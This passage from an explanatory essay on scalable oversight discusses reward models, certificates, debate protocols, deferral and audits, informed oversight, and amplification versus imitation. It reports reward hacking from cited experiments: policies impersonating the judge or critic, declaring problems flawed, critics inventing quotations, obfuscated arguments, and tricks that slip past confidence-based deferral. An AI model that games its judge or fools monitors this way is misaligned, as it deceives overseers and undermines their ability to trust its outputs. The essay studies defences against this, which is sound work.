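Every true claim then has a certificate $y$ that passes the check, and no false claim has one, however skilfully the policy writes. Ordinary arguments offer no such protection, because they can be persuasive even when the claim is false. For many kinds of claim, short certificates are known for the claim but not for its negation. For example, a listed route proves that a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, but nobody knows a short certificate for every network that has none.

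Certificates help most with verdicts that rest on long calculations or searches, which are the hardest to distil. In the warehouse example, an answer that lists the stock after each of the 200 orders turns one long calculation into 200 short checks that a network can do in parallel. A certificate can also supply missing information, such as a customer's account record, if the reward model can tell that the record is genuine. Certificates help least with expert judgement. An engineer who recognises a faulty circuit at a glance may have no short argument that a novice could check, although a reward model can often learn that kind of verdict from examples.

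Certificates bring back much of the compute that distillation was meant to save. If the overseer writes one for every answer, it has already judged every answer, and the developer could use its verdicts directly. Distillation saves compute only if something that needs less of it writes the certificates, such as the policy itself or a separate critic model. Suppose a critic generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token objection for each of the 128,000 answers in the modest training run. That comes to about 282 million tokens, or 37 hours at the processor speed used earlier. A scalar reward model can read the answer and the objection in one pass, so generating the objections takes nearly all of the compute.

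### Training against a judge that reads objections

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as a reward model that read an objection before scoring. It stayed fixed throughout training. The policy was a larger Gemini model that started slightly worse at the problems than the judge and soon overtook it. The policy's reward for solving a problem was the share of eight judge samples that called its final answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned one minus that reward.

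Without the critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training and in nearly all after 60%.

A policy rewarded by checking its answers against the correct ones reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% without the critic. The share of the gap that debate closed is

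$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

The steadier accuracy under debate matters more than this gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

This result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without a limit, the objections grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed during training. To prevent this, they limited the visible objection to 50 to 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, but let its hidden reasoning be any length. They acknowledge that a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

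The limit did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also objected to ambiguous wording and used bold text for emphasis. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the objection raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

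Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise errors better than it could explain them. They trained it on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. It learned to classify the solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when trained to persuade the fixed judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore reach the right verdict and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

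Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They mention a concurrent experiment that used easier problems and a policy whose reasoning was kept short. Accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Whether debate protects a judge seems to depend heavily on how the developer sets it up.

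### When an objection improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the judging step without training any model. A stronger model answered a problem, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the stronger model also argued for its own answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

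The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with how many of the answers that deserve the label receive it, so a judge that approves everything has a poor macro-F1. The table gives the gain from debate over the baseline. It also gives how often the judge did its own checking, measured on a reviewed set of verdicts that turned out to be right.

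| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, baseline | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
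| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or only 0.7 points better, so it had almost nothing to add. The judges in those two pairings also checked less once they had the critic's opinion, and tended to summarise it.

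Both conditions failed together in those two pairings, so we can't tell from the figures which one matters more. The transcripts give some evidence that each matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that was supposed to construct a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The program rejected a request only when $s<n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested $n=3$ and $s=3$, which the program should have rejected because the minimum for three nodes is 5. The judge then rejected the program.

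In another case, a program failed only when its input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0 that did not exist, and it rejected the objection with high confidence.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 points and barely changed the share of right answers that it rejected. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for the answer did not produce the same benefit, so the gain did not come simply from extra computation. The size of the gain is less certain, because with a simpler prompt the baseline judge in the first pairing did better and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

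In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within about three points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdicts directly. The judge is worth keeping because the critic might mislead. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study had no incentive to do so, since they chose their own side and received no training. Training like that used by Kenton and colleagues rewards the critic for attacking every solution, so an objection alone is little evidence that a solution is wrong. The verdict then depends on whether the judge can check the content of the objection.

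This difference may also explain why the two studies got different results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that a single objection gave nearly all of the benefit, and 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same when the debaters went on to reply to each other. In the DeepMind experiment, a reply helped the weakened judge considerably. A judge may not need a reply to an honest objection, but does need one when the objection contains invented quotations.

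### Errors that neither side can locate

A critic can only point out errors it can find. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people debating physics questions could exploit this limit. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

Some debates narrow a large claim step by step until the judge can check what remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value, the code's author traces the function, and the reviewer then disputes one library call in the trace. Eventually the judge only has to check which version of the library the production system uses. This works only if the reviewer knows which part to dispute at each step.

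Barnes and Christiano illustrate the failure with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number $X$ and state that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which, because that would help to factor the number, which nobody can do. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and the honest one can only say that there is an error somewhere.

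Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one is wrong, and the honest debater has no idea which. Checking a random step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,070 random checks. The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a true conclusion may need one. A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct argument contains a hidden error, and the judge hears almost the same exchange as when an honest debater says this about a flawed argument.

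Such arguments are not hard to build. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the subclaims are independent, ten of them would all be true for a wrong answer only about once in a thousand times. The debater may assume them all anyway, and a few false assumptions are usually enough to support a wrong answer.

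Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters could check with their own computation. If they can, they could also write out the whole argument for another model to read, and a clever debate adds little. Length is perhaps the more common obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of a calculation that a person can follow may be far too long to write, even when a model's own version is short. A developer who requires a complete written argument would then have to do without many correct answers.

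### A debate about probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes the need to locate the error. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high, too low or about right. The debate repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to check.

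If the person's verdict on the last subclaim is $v$ (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's probability was $\hat p$, the prover receives

$$a\,(v-\hat p)$$

where $a$ is 1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The estimator receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds have similar rewards for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

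Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

The prover gains nothing by hiding the error, because the estimator doesn't have to find it. The estimator only needs to assign the subclaims probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. This applies the idea of outcome indistinguishability to the subclaims of one particular prover.

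Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists for every prover, and they bound its size relative to the prover's. The bound grows with $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is about 164,000 for five subclaims and 11 billion for ten, though practical estimators might be much smaller than the bound. The proof builds the estimator from the true answers, which the developer doesn't have, so the developer would have to find it some other way in training.

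An honest prover also needs its argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If five studies all support a drug and the claim is that most of them do, at least three must be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho=5/3$. If the claim needs all five subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so $\rho=5$.

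This difference affects how many debates training requires, because training gets a useful signal after roughly $\rho^d$ debates, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five subclaims per step and four rounds, the full argument has 625 parts. The stable version needs on the order of 8 debates, while the version in which everything must hold needs on the order of 625, which is no better than checking parts at random.

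The guarantee against dishonest provers does not require stability, but the protocol rejects a true answer if all the arguments for it are unstable, much as retraining in the earlier example penalised true answers with no easily checked form. Mathematical proofs are one such case, because a single wrong step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling those with machine-checked proofs and using the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Their July 2026 revision also corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

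Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried unsuccessfully to train the protocol with language models. The models argued over answers to questions about passages that were often thousands of words long. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and commercial models checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to those checks, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

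Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they do not think it refutes the protocol. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to play the game. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims were barely related, and the estimator guessed near 0.5 even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol prevents it.

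### Training the policy to write checkable answers

A developer can also train the policy to produce answers that a weak reward model can check. The best-known example is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024. They repeatedly trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and trained larger provers to write solutions that it accepted. They trained some of the provers to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, so that it learned to resist them. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims to make reasoning easy to read and check, which is different from making the conclusion true.

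Later work has partly changed what checkability means in practice. After debate training, Kenton and colleagues discard the critic and keep only the policy's first solution. The policy learns to write solutions that hold up when a capable opponent looks for mistakes, which is a stronger demand than satisfying a small verifier. Formatting alone did not achieve this. When they told the policy to write short numbered steps and trained it without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in the plain baseline and then fell quickly.

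Checkable steps also have to support the final answer. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, including on recently released olympiad problems. An objection to a step can therefore be valid even when the answer is correct. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the judge has to ignore valid objections or solve the problem itself. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading with a rubric of small claims that the judge can check separately.

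### Sending uncertain cases back to the overseer

Deferral means passing a case that the reward model is unsure of back to the overseer. Suppose the overseer costs 1,000 units per verdict and the reward model costs 1, and the policy writes 100,000 answers. The reward model scores all of them and the developer defers a share $f$, so the total cost is

$$100{,}000\times(1+1{,}000f)$$

| Method | Reward model | Overseer | Total |
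|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.1 million | 0 | 0.1 million |
| Defer 5% | 0.1 million | 5 million | 5.1 million |
| Defer 50% | 0.1 million | 50 million | 50.1 million |
| Overseer judges everything | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |

Deferring only one answer in twenty saves about 95% of the overseer's cost, and deferring half saves about 50%. At a 5% deferral rate, the reward model's own cost is only about 2% of the total. A reward model that costs ten times as much but halves the deferral rate to 2.5% would reduce the total cost from 5.1 to 3.5 million.

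Deciding which answers to defer requires calibration. If a calibrated reward model gives an answer a score of $p$, its best guess at the verdict will be wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as spending $c$ units, deferring is worthwhile when

$$c\,\min(p,1-p)>1{,}000$$

For $c=5{,}000$, the developer should defer answers that score between 0.2 and 0.8. If the reward model gives 0.95 to answers that the overseer approves only 70% of the time, accepting each one causes an expected harm of 1,500 units. The developer would still accept them under this rule, because a score of 0.95 implies an expected harm of only 250 units.

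When calibration holds, deferral can remove the incentive to write answers that are hard to check. In the earlier example, such answers scored 0.6 whether or not they were correct. Answers with that score would go back to the overseer, so a hard-to-check answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn 0.32 on average, the same as a clear answer with that chance.

However, deferring hard answers to the overseer can take more resources as training goes on, because the share of hard answers can grow. Take the reward model that agrees with the overseer on 99% of easy answers and 50% of hard ones, and assume that its scores reveal which answers are hard. When 10% are hard, deferring all of them takes 10.1 million units and gives verdicts that match the overseer's 99.1% of the time. Once half are hard, maintaining that quality takes 50.1 million units. If the developer still defers only 10%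 of answers, agreement drops to 79.5%.

A critique can reduce the resources this takes. Suppose a critic and a judge that reads its objection together use 50 units per case and settle four out of five uncertain cases. If half of the 100,000 answers are uncertain, the critic and judge use 2.5 million units and leave 10,000 cases for the overseer. The total is 12.6 million units, about a quarter of what it would take to send every uncertain case to the overseer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) combines the two approaches in a related setting, using an exchange between a prover and a verifier for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough.

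### Errors made with confidence

Deferral can't correct a wrong verdict that the reward model gives with high confidence, because that answer never reaches the overseer. Policy training tends to produce such cases because it favours answers with high scores. In the DeepMind experiment without a critic, solutions that impersonated the judge earned high rewards despite having wrong answers. The reward was the share of eight votes in a solution's favour, so a high reward meant that most votes agreed, and a rule that deferred only split votes would have let many of these solutions through.

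Suppose the developer defers 5% of the 100,000 answers and 50,000 of the rest score 0.97. If the score is calibrated, the overseer would have rejected 1,500 of these. If the policy then learns a trick that makes wrong answers look sound, the share it would reject might rise to 30%, or 15,000 answers. The scores, the share of deferred answers and the cost of 5.1 million units would all stay the same, so nothing in the deferral system would reveal the change.

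To detect this, the developer can also send the overseer a random sample of the confident answers. Auditing 1% of the 95,000 answers that the reward model kept uses 950,000 units and raises the total to about 6.1 million. Around 500 of the audited answers would come from the group that scored 0.97. The overseer would reject about 15 of them if the scores were still calibrated, and about 150 after the policy had learned the trick. An audit of 950 answers would probably miss a trick that affected one confident answer in 10,000, so detecting a trick that rare would need a larger sample.

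## Whether the reward model has to keep up with repeated amplification

Certificates and deferral bring a weak reward model closer to the overseer's verdicts, but both have costs. Developers need them only if training goes wrong when the reward model falls behind. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A judge can train a policy well only if it understands what the policy knows about its own answers.
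2. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, so in practice the reward model is the judge, however capable the overseer is.
3. The reward model is weaker than the overseer.

If all three premises hold, a stronger overseer achieves little unless the reward model improves too. Each is open to a good objection, and the replies to those objections support a more limited conclusion.

### What a judge needs to know about an answer

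Informed oversight is the problem of judging an agent that may know more than the judge about its own work. In Christiano's example, a policy has to draw an original picture. The policy can cheat by altering one existing picture, but a judge can rule this out only by comparing the drawing with every existing picture. A judge that is more capable overall can still miss the copy because it doesn't know which picture the policy used.

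jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, describes what a judge's score needs in order to avoid this. The policy must be unable to predict any error in it. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an answer $y$, $B(y)$ the judge's score, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ the average given everything that the policy can work out. One way to write the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)]=\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]\quad\text{for every answer } y \text{ the policy could write}$$

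When this holds, the answer with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. The copied picture violates this condition. If 80% of the pictures that look original are original, a judge might score them all 0.8, but a copied picture has a true value of 0, and the policy that just copied it has the information to determine this.

The reward model may not have to keep up, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Razin and colleagues' reward model recognised Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly although it could not produce one. If most tasks were like that, a judge could be much weaker than the policy.

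jessicat replies with tasks where producing an answer is easier than checking it. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and the policy has to fill in some of the cells in a way that fits at least one of them. The policy can solve the whole puzzle and show part of its solution. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably differ from the policy's and so won't settle whether the policy's cells are valid.

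Another example uses a one-way function $O$, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but has no known practical way to recover an input from its output. The policy has to produce a string equal to $O(111x)$ for some $x$. If $x$ is 100 bits long, the policy can choose one and compute the function once, but a judge that sees only the output might have to try $2^{100}$ inputs, about $10^{30}$, to check it.

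A certificate solves both problems, because the policy can include its $x$ or its complete grid. But in a variant of the task, the string must not equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest policy can choose a string at random, but it has no simple way to show that it did. jessicat considers rewarding the policy for choosing in a provably random way, but doubts that this would extend to very different problems. For instance, it would not help a judge confirm that a picture contains no hidden message. Confirming that a code change contains no back door is similar, so the reply matters most where a verdict depends on something being absent.

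The judge could also reject any answer it doesn't understand. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested this and expected later rounds of amplification to make up the lost performance. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a more capable policy would keep finding more such actions. Under this rule, a policy could never propose a sound particle accelerator design that rests on physics the judge can't follow.

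### Fresh verdicts for a changing policy

During training, the overseer can keep judging a sample of the policy's current answers, and the developer can retrain the reward model on those verdicts. The second premise leaves this out, because it treats the reward model as the only judge. Christiano's plan relies on this continued judging and retraining. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation as the policy, he considers the extra computation acceptable as long as the overseer judges fewer than one answer in ten.

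Retraining has to be fast enough to keep up with changes in the policy. In the experiment of Rahman and colleagues, a policy that appended problems it could already solve reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. A developer who collected new verdicts every 200 steps would have noticed too late. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, expects training to change models slowly and smoothly, so that some earlier model, once amplified, can always oversee the current one. Dai doubts this, because people sometimes improve a design in one leap and future training algorithms might do the same.

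Dai also pointed out that a policy can benefit from a flaw it hasn't identified. An answer on an unrelated subject might trigger the flaw by chance and earn a high score, and training would then make similar answers more likely. The condition on the judge's score is therefore not quite strong enough. The training process must also be unable to find predictable errors, and it tries far more answers than the policy considers at any one time.

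Even fast retraining mostly corrects the reward model's average score for a kind of answer. In the earlier example, it removed most of the reward for bluffing but also the reward for sound hard-to-check answers, because the reward model still couldn't tell the two apart. Retraining on fresh verdicts can therefore stop the policy from exploiting the reward model even if the reward model doesn't learn what the overseer knows about those answers.

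### Keeping up with the policy or with the overseer

The third premise is usually true, although Yu and colleagues showed with their distilled judge that a student can outperform a noisy teacher. But the premise makes the wrong comparison. Informed oversight depends on what the policy knows, so a reward model weaker than the overseer may still know enough to judge the policy.

Suppose a policy proposes wing designs and the overseer tests each one in a wind tunnel. Of the designs that look reasonable, 40% pass, but neither the reward model nor the policy can predict which ones, so the reward model gives them all 0.4. The policy can't exploit that score, because it can't predict which designs would fail, but it also learns nothing from the tests. Christiano proposed a similar goal for reward functions. They should capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell", so that when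 two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. This goal is close to outcome indistinguishability with the policy as the observer.

One way to stop the reward model from falling behind the policy is to give it the policy's size and weights. In a comment quoted in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Christiano imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update affecting both, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". He expected that a question-answerer added after the agent was trained could not use the patterns the agent had learned from its main task, so its answers would be worse than the agent's and a poor basis for a reward.

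Sharing weights takes moderate extra computation. Reading a finished answer takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, so a scalar reward model of the policy's size would at most roughly double the arithmetic needed to generate answers. If the policy writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, scoring only the answer adds about a tenth to that arithmetic.

Shared weights contain only general knowledge, not what happened while the policy wrote a particular answer, such as which picture it looked at or which $x$ it chose. The reward model would therefore also need the policy's reasoning and a record of its tool calls. Christiano notes that supplying this information is simple if the policy looked up a picture during the task, because the developer can show the judge which one. It is much harder if the policy copied a picture it had memorised during training. The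 reward model may have the same picture in its weights, but training on verdicts does not guarantee that its score will reflect that memory.

By this argument, the reward model has to keep up with the policy and the search that training carries out to avoid being exploited, and with the overseer to pass on everything the overseer knows. Keeping up with the overseer matters more when a developer repeats amplification many times, because each round is supposed to make the policy better.

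### A team that grows inside a fixed model

In repeated amplification, each new version of the model $X$ learns to do alone what a person $H$ and several copies of the previous version did together. Suppose $H$ splits every question into three. At first $X$ is useless, so after one round it imitates one person working alone. After two rounds it imitates a person with three assistants of that kind, a team of four. After $k$ rounds, if distillation loses nothing, $X$ imitates a team of

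$$1+3+9+\dots+3^{k-1}=\frac{3^k-1}{2}$$

people. That is 29,524 people after ten rounds and about 1.7 billion after twenty. The overseer stays cheap to run because each round adds only one layer of subquestions to what $X$ already does. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to $X$.

The number of parameters in $X$ stays fixed, and in the forum discussion of Christiano's post *Against mimicry*, Dai argued that repeated amplification must therefore run out of model capacity. A weak version of this claim is easy to prove. A model with a fixed number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, has finitely many possible settings, so it can't keep getting strictly better forever. The proof doesn't show when improvement stops, which could be after five rounds or far beyond any level a developer needs. A developer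 can also postpone the limit by using a larger model in later rounds.

The limit should arrive earliest for verdicts that need long chains of calculation, and later for a model that writes out its reasoning.

Small losses in distillation can also add up before capacity runs out. One of the tasks of Christiano and colleagues was to find where an item ends up after applying the same rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times. $H$ asks $X$ where the item is after half of the repetitions, then asks the same question about that position. Each answer therefore needs two correct answers from the level below. Suppose $X$ loses 1% of correct answers whenever it learns a level, and that errors are independent. Its accuracy at level $d$ is then

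$$0.99^{\,2^d-1}$$

Accuracy would be 73% at level 5, where the questions are longest. With a loss of 0.1% per level, it would be 97%. The real losses must have been small, because $X$ learned the task nearly as fast as with ordinary training. But $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, which was slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was at the level below.

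Learning to answer the subquestions also takes up capacity. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must include every subquestion that arises, and that the mix of questions determines how $X$ allocates its capacity. A model that mainly needs to compare transit designs would also have to learn to forecast interest rates if the overseer asks about them.

Suppose a policy and a reward model of the same size both reach their limit. The overseer is still one round of amplification ahead, so it can reach some verdicts that neither model can. If the reward model gives the average verdict in those cases, progress stops but nothing else goes wrong. The outcome is worse when the policy can reason at length and the reward model scores in a single pass, since the policy may then learn to bluff. Copies of that policy would answer the next overseer's subquestions, and their bluffs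 could corrupt its verdicts. A reward model that falls behind the policy can therefore do more damage in repeated amplification than in a single round of training.

### A robot that copies best by failing

A developer could avoid the problem through distillation by imitation, which trains the policy to copy the overseer's answers directly, without a reward model. Part of its appeal is safety, since a perfect copy of a person would never do anything the person wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction.

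*Against mimicry* raises a problem that is not among the six. In its example, a person stacks blocks for a robot to imitate. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only by working slowly, which takes 10 seconds, but it can knock over a pile almost exactly as the person does.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour $q$ from the person's behaviour $p$ is

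$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_b q(b)\ln\frac{q(b)}{p(b)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes $b$. The person never stacks slowly, so any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite. Always failing gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.0$.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance that a robot trial and a human trial have the same outcome | Divergence from the person | Average score if a standing tower earns 1 |
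|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 1 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0 |

By both measures of similarity, the robot that always fails is closer to the person than the robot that always stacks slowly. The developer wants a slow success, but the demonstrations never include one. In the forum discussion, one commenter doubted that the problem was serious, because the developer could choose a measure that treats similar outcomes as close. Suppose a slow success is 1 unit from a fast one and a collapse is 10 units from either. Always stacking slowly then has a distance of $0.95\times1+0.05\times10=1.45$ from the person, and always failing has a distance of 9.5. This works for blocks, but written answers have no obvious measure of this kind. Such a measure would have to reflect which differences between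 two essays matter, and that is much of what a reward model is meant to learn.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes fixing this by changing the demonstrations. The developer trains another model to tell the person's behaviour from the robot's, then uses its output to help the person act more like the robot, for instance by stacking slowly. Christiano was unsure whether this could work, partly because finding a way to do a task within a weaker system's abilities can be harder than doing the task. In *Against mimicry*, he concludes that the sensible response is to go back to maximising a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well the robot achieves what the person was trying to do. Producing that score again requires a good judge.

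### Copying critiques and copying scores

Reward models can also have the block-stacking problem, learning the parts of an overseer's behavior that are easy to imitate without learning to find errors. Developers often train a generative reward model to reproduce an overseer's written critiques token by token. Suppose the overseer reads a program that squares a 32-bit integer and writes, "This overflows when n exceeds 46,340." A smaller model might need to work through the program for several paragraphs to find the same error, but no critique in its training data does that. It may instead learn to write a short, confident sentence with a plausible number in it, or to say that the program looks fine, as the overseer does when it finds nothing wrong.

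One earlier result fits this account, although the experiment did not establish the cause. In Yu and colleagues' work, the student that wrote an explanation with its verdict did worse in mathematics than the one that gave only the verdict. Other reward models, including those of Rahman and colleagues, have learned well from written verifications. Rahman and colleagues' overseer checked solutions step by step, so the student could learn checks it was able to carry out.

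A model that predicts a single score can give the average verdict for answers that look alike to it, such as 0.95 if the overseer approves 95% of them. The robot can't take an average in this way because nothing it can do is halfway between stacking the blocks quickly and failing.

A developer can keep the written reasoning and avoid the block-stacking problem by rewarding the model for reaching the overseer's verdict, whatever words it uses. Raj and colleagues trained their judge this way. Under that reward, a smaller model that traces the program for several paragraphs earns as much as one that spots the overflow at once.

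### Distilling by imitation or by reinforcement learning

The policy can either imitate an amplified overseer or learn from its verdicts through reinforcement learning. Dai asked Christiano what reinforcement learning adds and suggested the example of designing a strong cryptosystem, where one subtask is to try to break a candidate design. Dai thought that with imitation, the overseer would have to know how to divide the attack into subquestions, which seems to take an expert in code-breaking and would limit the attacks to known methods. With reinforcement learning, the overseer would only have to recognise an attack that works.

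Christiano replied that imitation doesn't need an expert either, because the overseer can reproduce reinforcement learning with a simple set of subquestions. It asks two copies of the model to solve the task, generates one random candidate, evaluates all three and keeps the best. The model then learns to imitate the result. Suppose the model's chance of finding a working attack is $p$ and the evaluation never makes a mistake. If we ignore the random candidate, which matters mainly at the start, the chance after $k$ rounds is

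$$1-(1-p)^{2^k}$$

A one-in-a-million chance of success rises to about 65% after 20 rounds and 98% after 22. The calculation assumes that distillation loses nothing, so it ignores the capacity limit. Christiano warned that this way of dividing the task is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it selects whatever the evaluation rates highly, even when the evaluation is wrong. He preferred to divide tasks in ways that avoid such a search, but accepted that trial and error may be the only approach to some problems.

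In either method, the result depends on the evaluation. Evaluating an attack is easy, because a judge can run it and see whether it recovers the message. Evaluating a cryptosystem is much harder, because the verdict depends on whether any attack exists. A reward model that reads only the design would have to predict the result of a long search for one.

Christiano gave several reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to imitation. Exactly imitating an expert is generally harder than solving the expert's task, and an approximate copy may lose what made the original useful. A robot that roughly copies how a person moves to pick up a glass may fail to pick it up. Imitation can also be harder for models that write one token at a time. Suppose an overseer picks two large primes, writes down their product and then writes the primes. A model imitating this answer has to write the product first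 and may then have to factor it, which is far harder than choosing two primes and multiplying them.

Dai was not convinced. He thought the problems of imitation might be less serious and easier to solve than the problem of a policy exploiting its reward. He also argued that an overseer can adapt its search to the situation, for example by limiting how many candidates it tries, while a training algorithm applies the same rules everywhere. Christiano replied that the overseer's flaws need fixing anyway, because a competitive system has to be able to search for highly rated actions when people use it, and amplification already does some search of its own.

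The two methods can also be combined. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* lists three ways to do this: weight the two losses, maximise the reward while keeping the imitation loss below a set level, or include the imitation loss in the reward. Christiano similarly suggested keeping the policy close to an attempted imitation, to make exploits less likely. The block-stacking case shows the difficulty. Suppose the person occasionally stacks slowly, in one trial in 10,000, so that the divergence is no longer infinite. The robot earns 1 for a standing tower and pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times its divergence from the person. At the optimum, the ratio of slow successes to failures is

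$$\frac{0.0001}{0.05}\,e^{1/\lambda}=0.002\,e^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$ the robot succeeds in only 23% of trials, and with $\lambda=0.1$ in 98%. The weaker penalty allows the slow successes, but it also allows unusual behaviour that only looks successful. If the robot could lean the blocks against a wall so that a camera recorded a standing tower, and the person did this as rarely as the slow success, the penalty would treat the two alike, and only a judge that could tell them apart would stop the trick.
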